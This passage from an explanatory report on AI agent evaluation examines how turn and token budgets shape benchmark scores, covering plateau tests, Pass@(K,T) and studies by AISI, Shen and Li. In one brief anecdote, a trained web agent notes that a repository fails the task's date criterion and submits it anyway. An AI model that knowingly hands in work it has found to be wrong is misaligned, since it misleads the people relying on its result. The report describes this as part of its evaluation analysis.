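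7. Mix the order of the runs, so that a change in the provider's service doesn't affect one cap more than the others.

Five repeats is also the number that McFadyen and colleagues used for each task and feedback condition. Small differences between caps may need more.

For the runs with a disclosed cap of 30, the prompt could include:

> You can use up to 30 turns on this task. Each response counts as one turn, even if it contains several tool calls. We will grade your work as it stands when you finish or run out of turns.

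Before each response, the harness would add a line such as "Turns used: 12. Turns left: 18." For the undisclosed runs, the evaluator would remove the counter and the first two sentences, and shorten the last to "We will grade your work as it stands when the run ends." At 60 turns, the two sets of runs would then differ only in what the model is told about its budget, so comparing their scores would directly estimate the effect of disclosure at that cap.

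To test whether agents stop too early, the evaluator can add a set of runs that continue to turn 60. Each time the agent tries to finish, the harness would reply:

> Your work has been saved. You still have turns left. Check what you have done, and change it only if you find a way to improve it.

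## Computing the curve, its slope and its plateau

To compute a budget curve from long runs, an evaluator needs one number from each run: the budget at which it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as zero at every budget below that point and as a success at every budget from there on. For run i and budget t,

Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where κᵢ is the budget at which run i first succeeded. A run that never succeeds stays at zero. The budget curve is the mean over all N runs:

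S(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ(t).

McFadyen and colleagues measure t in tokens, but the formula works equally well for turns. Suppose an evaluator does ten runs with a cap of 40 turns. Six of them first succeed at turns 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 38, and the other four never do.

| Budget | Runs that have succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 2 | 20% |
| 10 turns | 3 | 30% |
| 20 turns | 5 | 50% |
| 40 turns | 6 | 60% |

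The full curve rises in steps, by ten percentage points each time a run first succeeds. It is also imprecise, since a 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten runs is about 31% to 83%.

This formula suits runs that end at the first success or are scored by their best answer. When each cap has its own fresh runs, or when runs are scored by their last answer, the curve is the success rate measured at each cap.

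The curve doesn't show whether the four failed runs were still running at turn 40 or had stopped earlier, so the evaluator has to check the logs.

### The slope at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is still rising at the largest budget by comparing the score there with the score at half that budget:

slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase. They call a slope below one point per tenfold increase "weak remaining growth" and treat the curve as having reached a plateau.

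In the ten-run example, the slope is (60 − 50)/0.301, or about 33 points per tenfold increase in turns, so the curve has not flattened. The slope describes only the last doubling, so it doesn't show that 400 turns would bring success to 93%. It also can't be compared directly with a slope measured in tokens, because tokens grow faster than turns.

The result depends on a single run. If the run that succeeded at turn 38 had failed, the score would be 50% at both 20 and 40 turns, so the slope would be zero and the curve would count as flat. Lowering the cap from 40 to 39 turns would double the slope to 66 points with the same runs, because half the cap would be 19.5 turns and the run that succeeded at turn 20 would fall in the second half.

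If there are N runs, each one that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 100/(0.301 × N), or about 332/N, points to the slope. With fewer than 332 runs, the slope can therefore be below one point only if there are no such late successes. McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs and one late success adds 5.5 points.

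The SWE-Bench Pro curves rest on 500 runs each, so one late success adds 0.66 points, below the threshold, and two add 1.33, above it. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 was above the threshold only without feedback and Claude Opus 4.6 only with it. A difference of one or two runs could produce that pattern, so it is weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

A flat slope can also reflect either weak or strong performance. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network, scored by how many of its 32 steps the agent completes. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models both reached a plateau on it. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have run out of ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high score. An evaluator should therefore report the height of a plateau along with its position.

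The onset is the smallest budget at which success exceeds 5%, which is turn 3 in the ten-run example. The post-onset slope is the average gain in success per tenfold increase in budget, measured from the onset to the plateau, or to the cap if there is no plateau. In the example, it is (60 − 10)/log₁₀(40/3), or about 44 percentage points.

### A statistical test for a plateau

The slope at the cap has no margin of error. Li and colleagues propose a definition of a plateau that includes one. On their benchmark, General AgentBench, they compare each budget with the next larger one and check whether the gain is bigger than chance would explain.

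For each task i, they take the difference between its success rates at the two budgets:

dᵢ = p̂ᵢ(larger budget) − p̂ᵢ(smaller budget).

With one run per budget, dᵢ is 1 if only the larger budget succeeded, −1 if only the smaller one did, and 0 otherwise. They average these differences to get d̄ and calculate a lower confidence bound for the true gain:

C = d̄ − z · σ̂ · √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

Here n is the number of tasks tested, N is the number of tasks in the collection they came from, and z is 1.645 for a 95% one-sided bound. Li and colleagues estimate the standard error σ̂ with a bootstrap. They draw n of the observed differences at random, allowing repeats, and average them. They do this 10,000 times, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of those averages.

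If C is above zero, the step counts as a real gain. The plateau is the budget reached by the last step that passes this test. If no step passes, the plateau is the smallest budget, and if every step passes, it lies beyond the tested range.

Li and colleagues work through the method for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on 189 search tasks drawn from 1,909. They tested context budgets from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens in steps of 16,000. The lower bound on the change in accuracy was positive for the first three steps but shrank as the budget grew. For the last step it was −4.5 percentage points, so the plateau is at 112,000 tokens. The negative bound means that the data could not rule out a fall in accuracy of up to about 4.5 points, not that accuracy fell by that much.

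The explanation of this example mentions a "min rule", which suggests stopping at the first step without a significant gain, whereas the formal definition uses the last step that has a significant gain. Both rules give 112,000 tokens here, but they would give different results for a curve that stalls and then rises again. Evaluators should state which rule they use.

#### Why pairing helps

Comparing each task with itself removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with 20 turns and 58 with 40 turns. If the two results came from unrelated sets of 100 tasks, the standard error of the eight-point gain would be about 7.0 points. The lower bound would be 8 − 1.645 × 7.0, or about −3.6, so the gain could be luck.

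Now suppose both budgets were tested on the same 100 tasks, and the larger budget turned ten failures into successes and two successes into failures. Results on the other 88 tasks didn't change, so they add very little to the uncertainty. The standard error falls to about 3.4 points and the lower bound rises to about +2.5, so the paired comparison shows a gain even though the scores are the same as before.

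If there are several runs per task, the evaluator should average them within each task and then resample tasks, because five runs of one task aren't five independent tasks. Repeated runs reduce the noise from random variation between runs. If a task has a 50% chance of success at both budgets, this noise adds 0.5 to the variance of the difference between its results at the two budgets with one run per budget, and 0.1 with five. Tasks also differ in how much they benefit from a larger budget, and only adding more tasks can average out that variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes related work for too often basing success rates on a single run and rarely reporting the number of runs.

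The square-root factor in the formula narrows the margin when the sample is a large part of the collection. For the 189 search tasks, it narrows the margin by about 5%, which is justified if the claim is about the 1,909 tasks in the collection. An evaluator who wants to generalize to other search tasks should leave the factor out.

#### Failing to find a gain

The main weakness of this definition is that it treats a failure to detect a gain as a plateau. The ten-run example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose each run was on a different task, drawn from a very large collection. The three steps have these lower bounds:

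| Step | Gain | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 turns | 10 points | −5.6 points |
| 10 to 20 turns | 20 points | −0.8 points |
| 20 to 40 turns | 10 points | −5.6 points |

None of the bounds is above zero, so the definition puts the plateau at five turns, even though success tripled between 5 and 40. Comparing those two budgets gives a gain of 40 points, with a lower bound of about 14. The normal approximation behind these bounds is rough with only ten tasks, but the definition can also place the plateau too early in larger samples. Li and colleagues note that spacing the budgets more closely locates the plateau more precisely. But with a fixed number of tasks, closer spacing divides the same total gain into smaller steps, which are harder to detect.

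To claim that a curve has flattened, an evaluator should also check that the upper bound, d̄ + 1.645 · σ̂, is below the smallest gain that would matter. For the step from 20 to 40 turns, the upper bound is about 26 points, so ten runs can't establish a plateau.

Testing many steps creates the opposite risk of finding a false gain on a flat curve. With four steps and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false gain could be as high as 20%, and a false gain at the last step would move the plateau to the largest budget. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing the error rate by the number of steps. With four steps, each test uses a 1.25% error rate, which raises z from 1.645 to 2.24.

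### Counting several attempts with Pass@(K,T)

The curves so far give the chance that one attempt succeeds. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced Pass@(K,T), the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts of at most T turns each. If an evaluator has run a task n times with a cap of T, and c runs succeeded, the estimate is

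Pass@(K,T) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of K runs that contain no success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this estimator is unbiased, so over many repeated evaluations it averages to the true value, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, for a task with success rate p.

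If the ten runs in the example were all on the same task, the estimates would be:

| Budget per attempt | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 20% | 53% | 78% |
| 10 turns | 30% | 71% | 92% |
| 20 turns | 50% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 40 turns | 60% | 97% | 100% |

Going from 20 to 40 turns adds ten points for a single attempt, five points for three attempts and less than half a point for five. An evaluator who plotted only K = 5 would see a plateau at 20 turns, although half of the individual attempts still failed at that limit.

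A high K hides unreliability because one success in K attempts counts as solving the task. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. When K equals the number of runs, the estimate for a task is 100% if even one run succeeded and 0% otherwise.

Zhai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, a search tool and tested it on 100 questions that required comparing two things, such as two people or places. They ran each question 64 times at each cap. When they raised the cap from two rounds of interaction to five, Pass@(64,T) stayed at 82%, which concealed a fall in the success rate for a single attempt from 31.6% to 18.6%.

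This fall also conflicts with their claim that Pass@(K,T) can never decrease as T grows. Their proof assumes that a run that succeeds within a small cap would go the same way under a larger one. But they started fresh runs for each cap, and an agent allowed to keep searching might fail on a question it would have answered correctly if it had to answer after two searches.

They also define a plateau, using K = 64, as the smallest T after which the next increase in T adds less than a chosen tolerance. At this plateau, more turns stop making new tasks solvable, but the reliability of single attempts may still be changing.

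Zhu and colleagues use K = 8 for their budget curves. A score of 57% on such a curve could mean that the agent always solves 57% of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. A user who gets one attempt per task would succeed 57% of the time with the first agent and 10% of the time with the second.

Publishing the K = 1 curve beside any curve with a higher K solves most of this problem. Another option is to require more than one success. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable by a model only if at least two runs solve it, and separately report how often the model solves those tasks.

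At the other extreme, pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its estimated chance of succeeding in all 20 attempts was 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimate, 48%.

### Summarizing a curve in one number

A leaderboard or an abstract usually has room for one number per system. METR reviews several ways to summarize a curve of score against the money, time or tokens used. Comparing two agents shows how these summaries differ. Agent A is the agent in the ten-run example. Agent B also has ten runs, of which five first succeed at turns 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the other five never succeed.

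| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 10 turns | 30% | 50% |
| Score at 40 turns | 60% | 50% |
| Score at the plateau | No plateau by 40 turns | 50% |
| Turns needed for 50% success | 20 | 9 |
| Turns needed for 60% success | 38 | Not reached |
| Slope at the cap, per tenfold budget | 33 points | 0 points |

A **score at a fixed budget** is the usual way to report a test result, and METR considers it sufficient for most purposes if scores level off at a fairly low budget. It misleads when the curves are still rising or cross. Agent B wins at 10 turns, the agents tie at 20, and Agent A wins at 40. Evaluators can still choose a low budget deliberately, because at a high budget every system may score near 100%, which hides the differences between them.

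**The score at the plateau** comes closer to measuring what an agent can do when the budget doesn't limit it. It is undefined for an agent that is still improving, like Agent A, and it depends on the rule for identifying a plateau. It also doesn't show how much budget an agent needs to reach the plateau. Two agents could both level off at 50%, one after nine turns and the other after 900.

**Budget needed for a fixed score.** METR notes that researchers often use this measure to track how quickly the budget needed for a given level of performance is falling. It is undefined for a system that never reaches the target score, so an average across systems can leave out the weakest ones. It can also jump when the target changes slightly. Agent A needs 20 turns to reach 50%, but 38 to reach 51%. The budget is a cap, and many runs end before reaching it, so it is not the average amount used per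 success.

This measure would be enough to compare generations of models if each new model could do the same work with a constant fraction of the budget. METR doubts this is typical, because newer models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any budget.

The slope at the cap is one measure of **returns to spending**. It assumes that each tenfold increase in budget adds a similar number of points, which METR calls log-linear scaling. The alternative is log-log scaling, in which each 1% increase in budget raises the score by a similar percentage, called the elasticity. Agent A's score rises from 20% to 30% between 5 and 10 turns, and from 50% to 60% between 20 and 40. Its slope is 33 points per tenfold increase both times, but its elasticity falls from 0.58 to 0.26 because ten points are a smaller relative improvement on 50% than on 20%. METR also warns that a curve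 may follow neither pattern.

A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. Agent B's slope is zero partly because it did all its work in the first nine turns. Slopes also shrink near the top of the scale, where small gains may matter most. If doubling the budget raises success from 99% to 99.25%, a quarter of the remaining failures disappear, but the slope is only 0.8 points per tenfold increase, which counts as weak growth under McFadyen and colleagues' convention. For such cases METR suggests −log₁₀(1 − p), the "number of nines of reliability", which is 1 at 90% success, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%.

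METR also describes an expenditure-adjusted score, which subtracts the cost of the budget from the value of the result and assumes that each agent gets its best budget. Suppose a success is worth $1, each turn costs two cents, and a run stops as soon as it succeeds. Agent A does best with a cap of 20 turns, where it succeeds half the time and uses 14.8 turns on average, for a net value of about 20 cents per task. Agent B does best with a cap of nine turns, for a net value of about 35 cents. If a turn costs half a cent instead, Agent A's best cap rises to 38 turns and its net value rises to 48 cents, compared with 46 cents for Agent B. The measure uses the whole curve, but the ranking holds only for people who pay similar prices per turn and value a success about equally.

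## When more turns and tool calls improve results

Shen and colleagues used WebArena to test their argument that agents should act more rather than think longer. WebArena is a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a discussion forum and a map. Their agent ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, and could take up to 30 steps per task, although most tasks need only about six. When told to reason before each action, it completed an average of 23.8% of 62 tasks over three runs.

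The agent had so many unused steps that a higher limit would probably have changed little. Shen and colleagues instead made it use more of the steps it already had. Whenever it declared a task finished, they told it to "pause, check the web page, and think again". It could then confirm its answer or keep working. In one task, the agent had stopped because a customer's address book displayed the right address. When told to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address and went back to do so.

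### Checking again, thinking longer and voting

Shen and colleagues compared this with two ways of using more tokens on each step. In one, they made the agent extend its reasoning before acting, up to four times per step. In the other, called best-of-n, the model proposed three, five or seven candidate actions and the agent took the most common one. Because the vote is on each action, this doesn't test how the agent would do with several separate attempts at the task.

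Repeated checking raised success to at least 28%. Longer thinking levelled off at around 26%, and voting gained the least despite using the most tokens. For a similar number of tokens, both alternatives gained less than three percentage points. The agent changed its next action about 25% of the time after a check, but only 15% of the time after longer thinking, and most of those changes just reordered its subtasks.

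The differences are small. Three runs of 62 tasks make 186 attempts, so the rise from 23.8% to 28% is about eight extra successes. After one round of each method, checking scored 26.1%, voting 25.0% and longer thinking 24.8%, a spread of two or three successes. The steeper rise from repeated checking is better evidence than that ranking, but it comes from one small model on one benchmark. Success also fell on the map tasks, and too many checks made results worse.

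### Training agents to use more steps

Prompting an agent at the end of a task doesn't teach it when to explore along the way, so Shen and colleagues also trained one. The agent attempted many tasks, and they trained the model to imitate its successful attempts. They raised the step limit as training went on, from 10 to 20 and then 30, and compared the result with training at a fixed limit:

| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
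|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, which uses real websites, an agent trained with a 30-step limit from the start did worse than it did with no training, because it drifted into aimless exploration. In smaller experiments, agents that started training with a long limit learned to treat going back or clicking random links as useful in itself, while an agent trained with a five-step limit tended to stop too early.

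The agent trained with a rising limit learned to backtrack. In one task, it had to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. A pop-up blocked the first recipe it opened and the second gave no temperature, so it returned to the list and found one that met the conditions. Earlier in training, it had kept retrying the first recipe. It also wrote less reasoning per step as its attempts grew longer, so it was partly replacing reasoning with more actions.

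Exploration didn't help on every site. On GitHub tasks, success fell from 54.8% before training to 45.2% after it. The untrained model already had good knowledge of the site, while the trained agent sometimes searched the wider web instead of using the site's filters, and picked up distracting information.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) had similar results in *WEBAGENT-R1*. When they raised the maximum number of interactions on a smaller version of WebArena, success rose for agents that relied on prompting alone, agents trained on examples, and agents trained by trial and error. They also found that telling OpenAI's o4-mini to think in a set format raised its success rate from 15.9% to 36.9%. Its responses stayed about the same length, but it took ten steps per task instead of five. That comparison changed the prompt rather than the interaction limit, so better decisions could have caused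 both the extra steps and the extra successes.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *AgentGym-RL* that every model they tested improved with more turns. When they trained agents on search questions with a limit of ten turns, performance rose quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five, performance was more stable but levelled off, and a limit that grew during training worked best. More turns therefore help an agent more if it has been trained to use them.

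### The AISI study of seven benchmarks

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published a much broader test of larger budgets. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Models | Largest budget (tokens) |
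|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
| Capture-the-flag | Finding a secret by breaking into a system | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
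| The Last Ones | Attack on a simulated corporate network | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

Each model made five attempts at every task with oracle feedback and, in the main experiment, another five without it, for a total of almost 24,000 attempts on the first five benchmarks. All the models in the main experiment used the same simple harness, which summarized earlier turns whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, allowed up to 999 submissions, and let the model think for up to 16,000 tokens per response. Agents had tools for running commands and code on the terminal, software and mathematics tasks. They had no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam, so an extra turn there only gave them another chance to think and answer.

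McFadyen and colleagues then measured how much the average score rose between the top of the range that published tests usually allow and the largest budget they tried. In the table, the last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget:

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
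| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores showed little raw gain, but the budget rose by only a factor of 1.4, compared with ten on FrontierMath and 625 on HealthBench. Relative to the increase in budget, Terminal-Bench scores were rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro scores were nearly flat by 16 million tokens. HealthBench scores were flat across almost the whole range, since every model levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

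The FrontierMath gain is the least certain. It was 11.7 points, or about 1.4 of the 12 tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues give a margin of ±11.0 points. They warn that newer models may have trained on some of these public problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam has a margin of ±10.4 points and depended heavily on feedback. It was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

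In July 2026, AISI stated that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same two benchmarks are smaller because they cover only budgets above 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement had already occurred.

The "25%" is also probably a relative increase rather than 25 percentage points. AISI gives a similar figure for Humanity's Last Exam, about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but the average score on that benchmark rose by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores are based on the best answer so far and can't fall as tokens increase, so the average gain between 1 million and 5 million tokens can't have been 22 points.

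If the software figure is also relative, the two accounts are consistent. Terminal-Bench scores averaged 65.7% at 10 million tokens. A 25% relative increase would put the starting average at about 53%, so a tenfold increase in budget would have added about 13 points. This is a little steeper than the rate of 9.2 at the top of the range, as expected if the curve is slowly levelling off.

How much a cap lowers a test's score depends on where it falls on the curve. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the cap beyond 250 turns (about 16 million tokens) would add almost nothing. At 50 turns (under half a million tokens), the score is still rising steeply, so the same model could score far higher with a larger budget.

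### Second tries and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from submissions after the first by comparing the share of attempts whose first answer was correct with the share that had any correct answer. HealthBench awards points, so they counted an answer there as correct if it scored above the median of 0.38.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Answers needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
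|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |

Extra submissions helped on every benchmark. Oracle feedback, which tells the model whether each submission was right, made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, success rose from about 24% on the first answer to about 50% with feedback and about 33% without it. Some of that difference could come from ruling out wrong answers, since even without multiple-choice questions, a question whose answer is a small whole number has few possible answers.

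On the exam and SWE-Bench Pro, attempts that succeeded with feedback used slightly more submissions than those that succeeded without it. This is likely because a model keeps searching when told its answer is incorrect, but tends to settle on an answer and repeat it when it gets no feedback. On the exam, 98% of attempts without feedback ended when the model repeated an answer.

The same study's claim that scoring by the first or last answer would leave SWE-Bench Pro results unchanged can be true only of the last answer. If submissions after the first add 12.7 points without feedback, counting only the first answer must lower the score by 12.7 points.

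#### Why the HealthBench gain is doubtful

HealthBench scores hardly rose as the token budget increased, yet extra submissions appear to have added more than 12 points. This is partly because of the grading and partly because the first few answers fit within 16,000 tokens, so their benefit comes before the range in which McFadyen and colleagues looked for further gains.

McFadyen and colleagues checked the language model that graded HealthBench against two stronger models. On answers where the stronger models roughly agreed, the grader's errors averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. They argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions. That is true for an average score but not for the best of several scores, which is more likely to be one that the grader rated too generously.

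Suppose an answer's correct score is 0.30, below the cutoff of 0.38. With normally distributed errors of that size, the grader would pass it about 37% of the time. If a model submits three answers of the same quality and the errors are independent, at least one would pass about 75% of the time. The real errors cluster on particular conversations, so the effect is probably smaller. Still, part of the HealthBench gain could come from repeated grading rather than better answers.

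### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can give them all to one attempt or give ten attempts 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalysing the runs they already had. They counted a task as solved if any of the attempts solved it within its share of the budget. At the largest budget for each benchmark, the average results were:

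| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Below the budgets in the last column, splitting the budget across separate attempts worsens results because each attempt is too short. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when each had more than about 2.3 million tokens. On HealthBench, about 2,300 tokens each was enough, because an attempt can be a single reply.

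At the largest budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten split attempts than with one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The average gain on FrontierMath is only a third of a task, so the results there don't favor either option.

The grading problem also affects the large gain on HealthBench, one of the two benchmarks without tools, where ten attempts give the grader even more chances to err in the model's favor. HealthBench's single-attempt score is about 50% largely because the cutoff was placed at the median. Grading errors can't explain the large gain on Humanity's Last Exam, the other benchmark without tools, because the grader almost never accepted a wrong answer there.

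But the exam comparison is between unequal amounts of work. A single attempt was allowed 5 million tokens but usually ended early because the model kept repeating an answer. Ten attempts can use much more of the same allowance because each starts fresh. The result is therefore good evidence that restarting helps a model that has settled on a wrong answer, but weaker evidence that ten short attempts would beat one long attempt that kept trying new approaches.

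The gains of three points on SWE-Bench Pro and six points on Terminal-Bench would shrink if the user had to choose among ten finished solutions without the benchmarks' hidden tests.

### Security tasks with very large budgets

The clearest cases of steady improvement come from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, an organization with its own private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used methods that let the agent keep track of a long history within a limited context window.

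Average success rates kept rising in both sets of tests. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. At that rate, going from 50 million to 250 million tokens would add about as much as going from 10 million to 50 million did. The trend must end because success can't exceed 100%, but ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were all still improving at 50 million. AISI later reported that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million.

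Irregular's results are useful because Irregular measured budgets in turns. Most other evidence on large budgets is measured in tokens, which depend on both the number of turns and their length. Irregular and AISI used different tasks as well as different units, so their curves can't be used to convert turns to tokens.

AISI lists several limits on these findings. There were enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely. The tests couldn't fully separate the harness's contribution from the model's, although older models gained less under the same kind of harness. The pattern may also be specific to security work, since METR's results suggest that performance on some software tasks stops improving at high token budgets.

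### Do extra turns pay where agents can check their work?

AISI suggests that these differences arise because more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. However, it lists the question as open. The explanation fits the two extremes. An agent in a capture-the-flag task can try an attack and see whether it worked, and those curves kept rising. A model answering a medical question cannot examine a patient or run a test, and the HealthBench curves were flat.

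But those two benchmarks also differ in how much work they require. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The token count grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A long task needs a large budget whether or not the agent can check its work, and a medical reply is short, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show whether a larger budget helps because the agent can check its work or because the task is long.

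The feedback experiment is a better test of whether checking makes extra turns useful, because it kept the tasks, models and budgets the same and changed only what the model learned after each answer. If checking is why extra turns help, feedback should help most where the agent had no check of its own. Feedback raised the gain from extra submissions from 9.3 to 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent had no such check. It had no significant effect on eventual success on Terminal-Bench, where the agent could already run commands and look at the results. SWE-Bench Pro falls in between, because an agent can run code there, but the benchmark's hidden tests can still catch mistakes that the agent's own checks would miss.

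HealthBench fits this pattern less well. With feedback, the model learned its exact number of points after each answer, yet raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only about half a point on the benchmark's 100-point scale. An agent needs to be able to improve a wrong answer as well as detect it, and from a total the model could infer only that something was missing, not what. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that scores on the benchmark may depend mostly on what the model already knows, in which case more checking wouldn't supply a missing fact.

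The explanation also doesn't easily account for results on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 8.3 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens even without tools or feedback. The models may have caught errors by reworking their reasoning, which is a kind of checking. But a model got credit for its best answer even if it later abandoned that answer, so some of the gain may come from making more guesses.

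An agent also has to act on what it finds when it checks. One of Shen and colleagues' trained agents had to find a GitHub repository created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the date didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. It had steps left and had noticed the error, so neither a larger budget nor a better way of checking would have been enough by itself.

SWE-Bench Pro would be a good benchmark for testing whether extra turns help because the agent can check its work. An evaluator could run the same repairs at several budgets, once with code execution allowed and once with it blocked, and compare how quickly scores rise with the budget. Task length would be the same in both conditions, so a slower rise without execution would be evidence for this explanation.

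## When more turns stop helping or do harm

The main evidence that longer runs can fail to help comes from General AgentBench, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026 and later revised. Its 496 tasks come from seven existing tests and cover web search, coding, tool use (including customer support) and reasoning over long documents. The agent must choose from all 301 tools for every kind of task, whereas the original tests provide only the tools it needs.

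All ten models that Li and colleagues tested had lower average scores with the full set of tools. GPT-5's average fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.4% to 45.0%. Part of the problem was that agents called the wrong tools. On WebVoyager tasks, about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls went to tools meant for other kinds of work. Such calls would quickly use up a small tool-call budget.

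### Where the curves flatten or fall

Li and colleagues ran their budget sweep on five of the ten models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which left out GPT-5 and the Claude models. The harness prompted agents that tried to finish early to verify their reasoning, consider alternative approaches and search for missing information, and prompted them to answer immediately when the history reached the budget.

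Each curve shows the five models' average score at each budget. Budgets range from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of accumulated history, or from 128,000 to 192,000 for reasoning.

| Domain | Smallest budget | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Coding | 13.9% | 16.2% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 15.3% |
| Reasoning | 36.0% | 40.1% | 40.5% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
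| Tool use | 45.3% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 36.5% |

Search scores mostly rose. Coding scores rose, then lost most of the gain. Reasoning scores hardly changed after the second budget, and tool-use scores fell from the start.

Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. In search, Qwen3-235B rose from 5.1% to 18.1%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 20.6% to 12.6% after dropping as low as 5.5%. In tool use, Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 48.9% to 33.8% at the first increase and ended at 30.3%.

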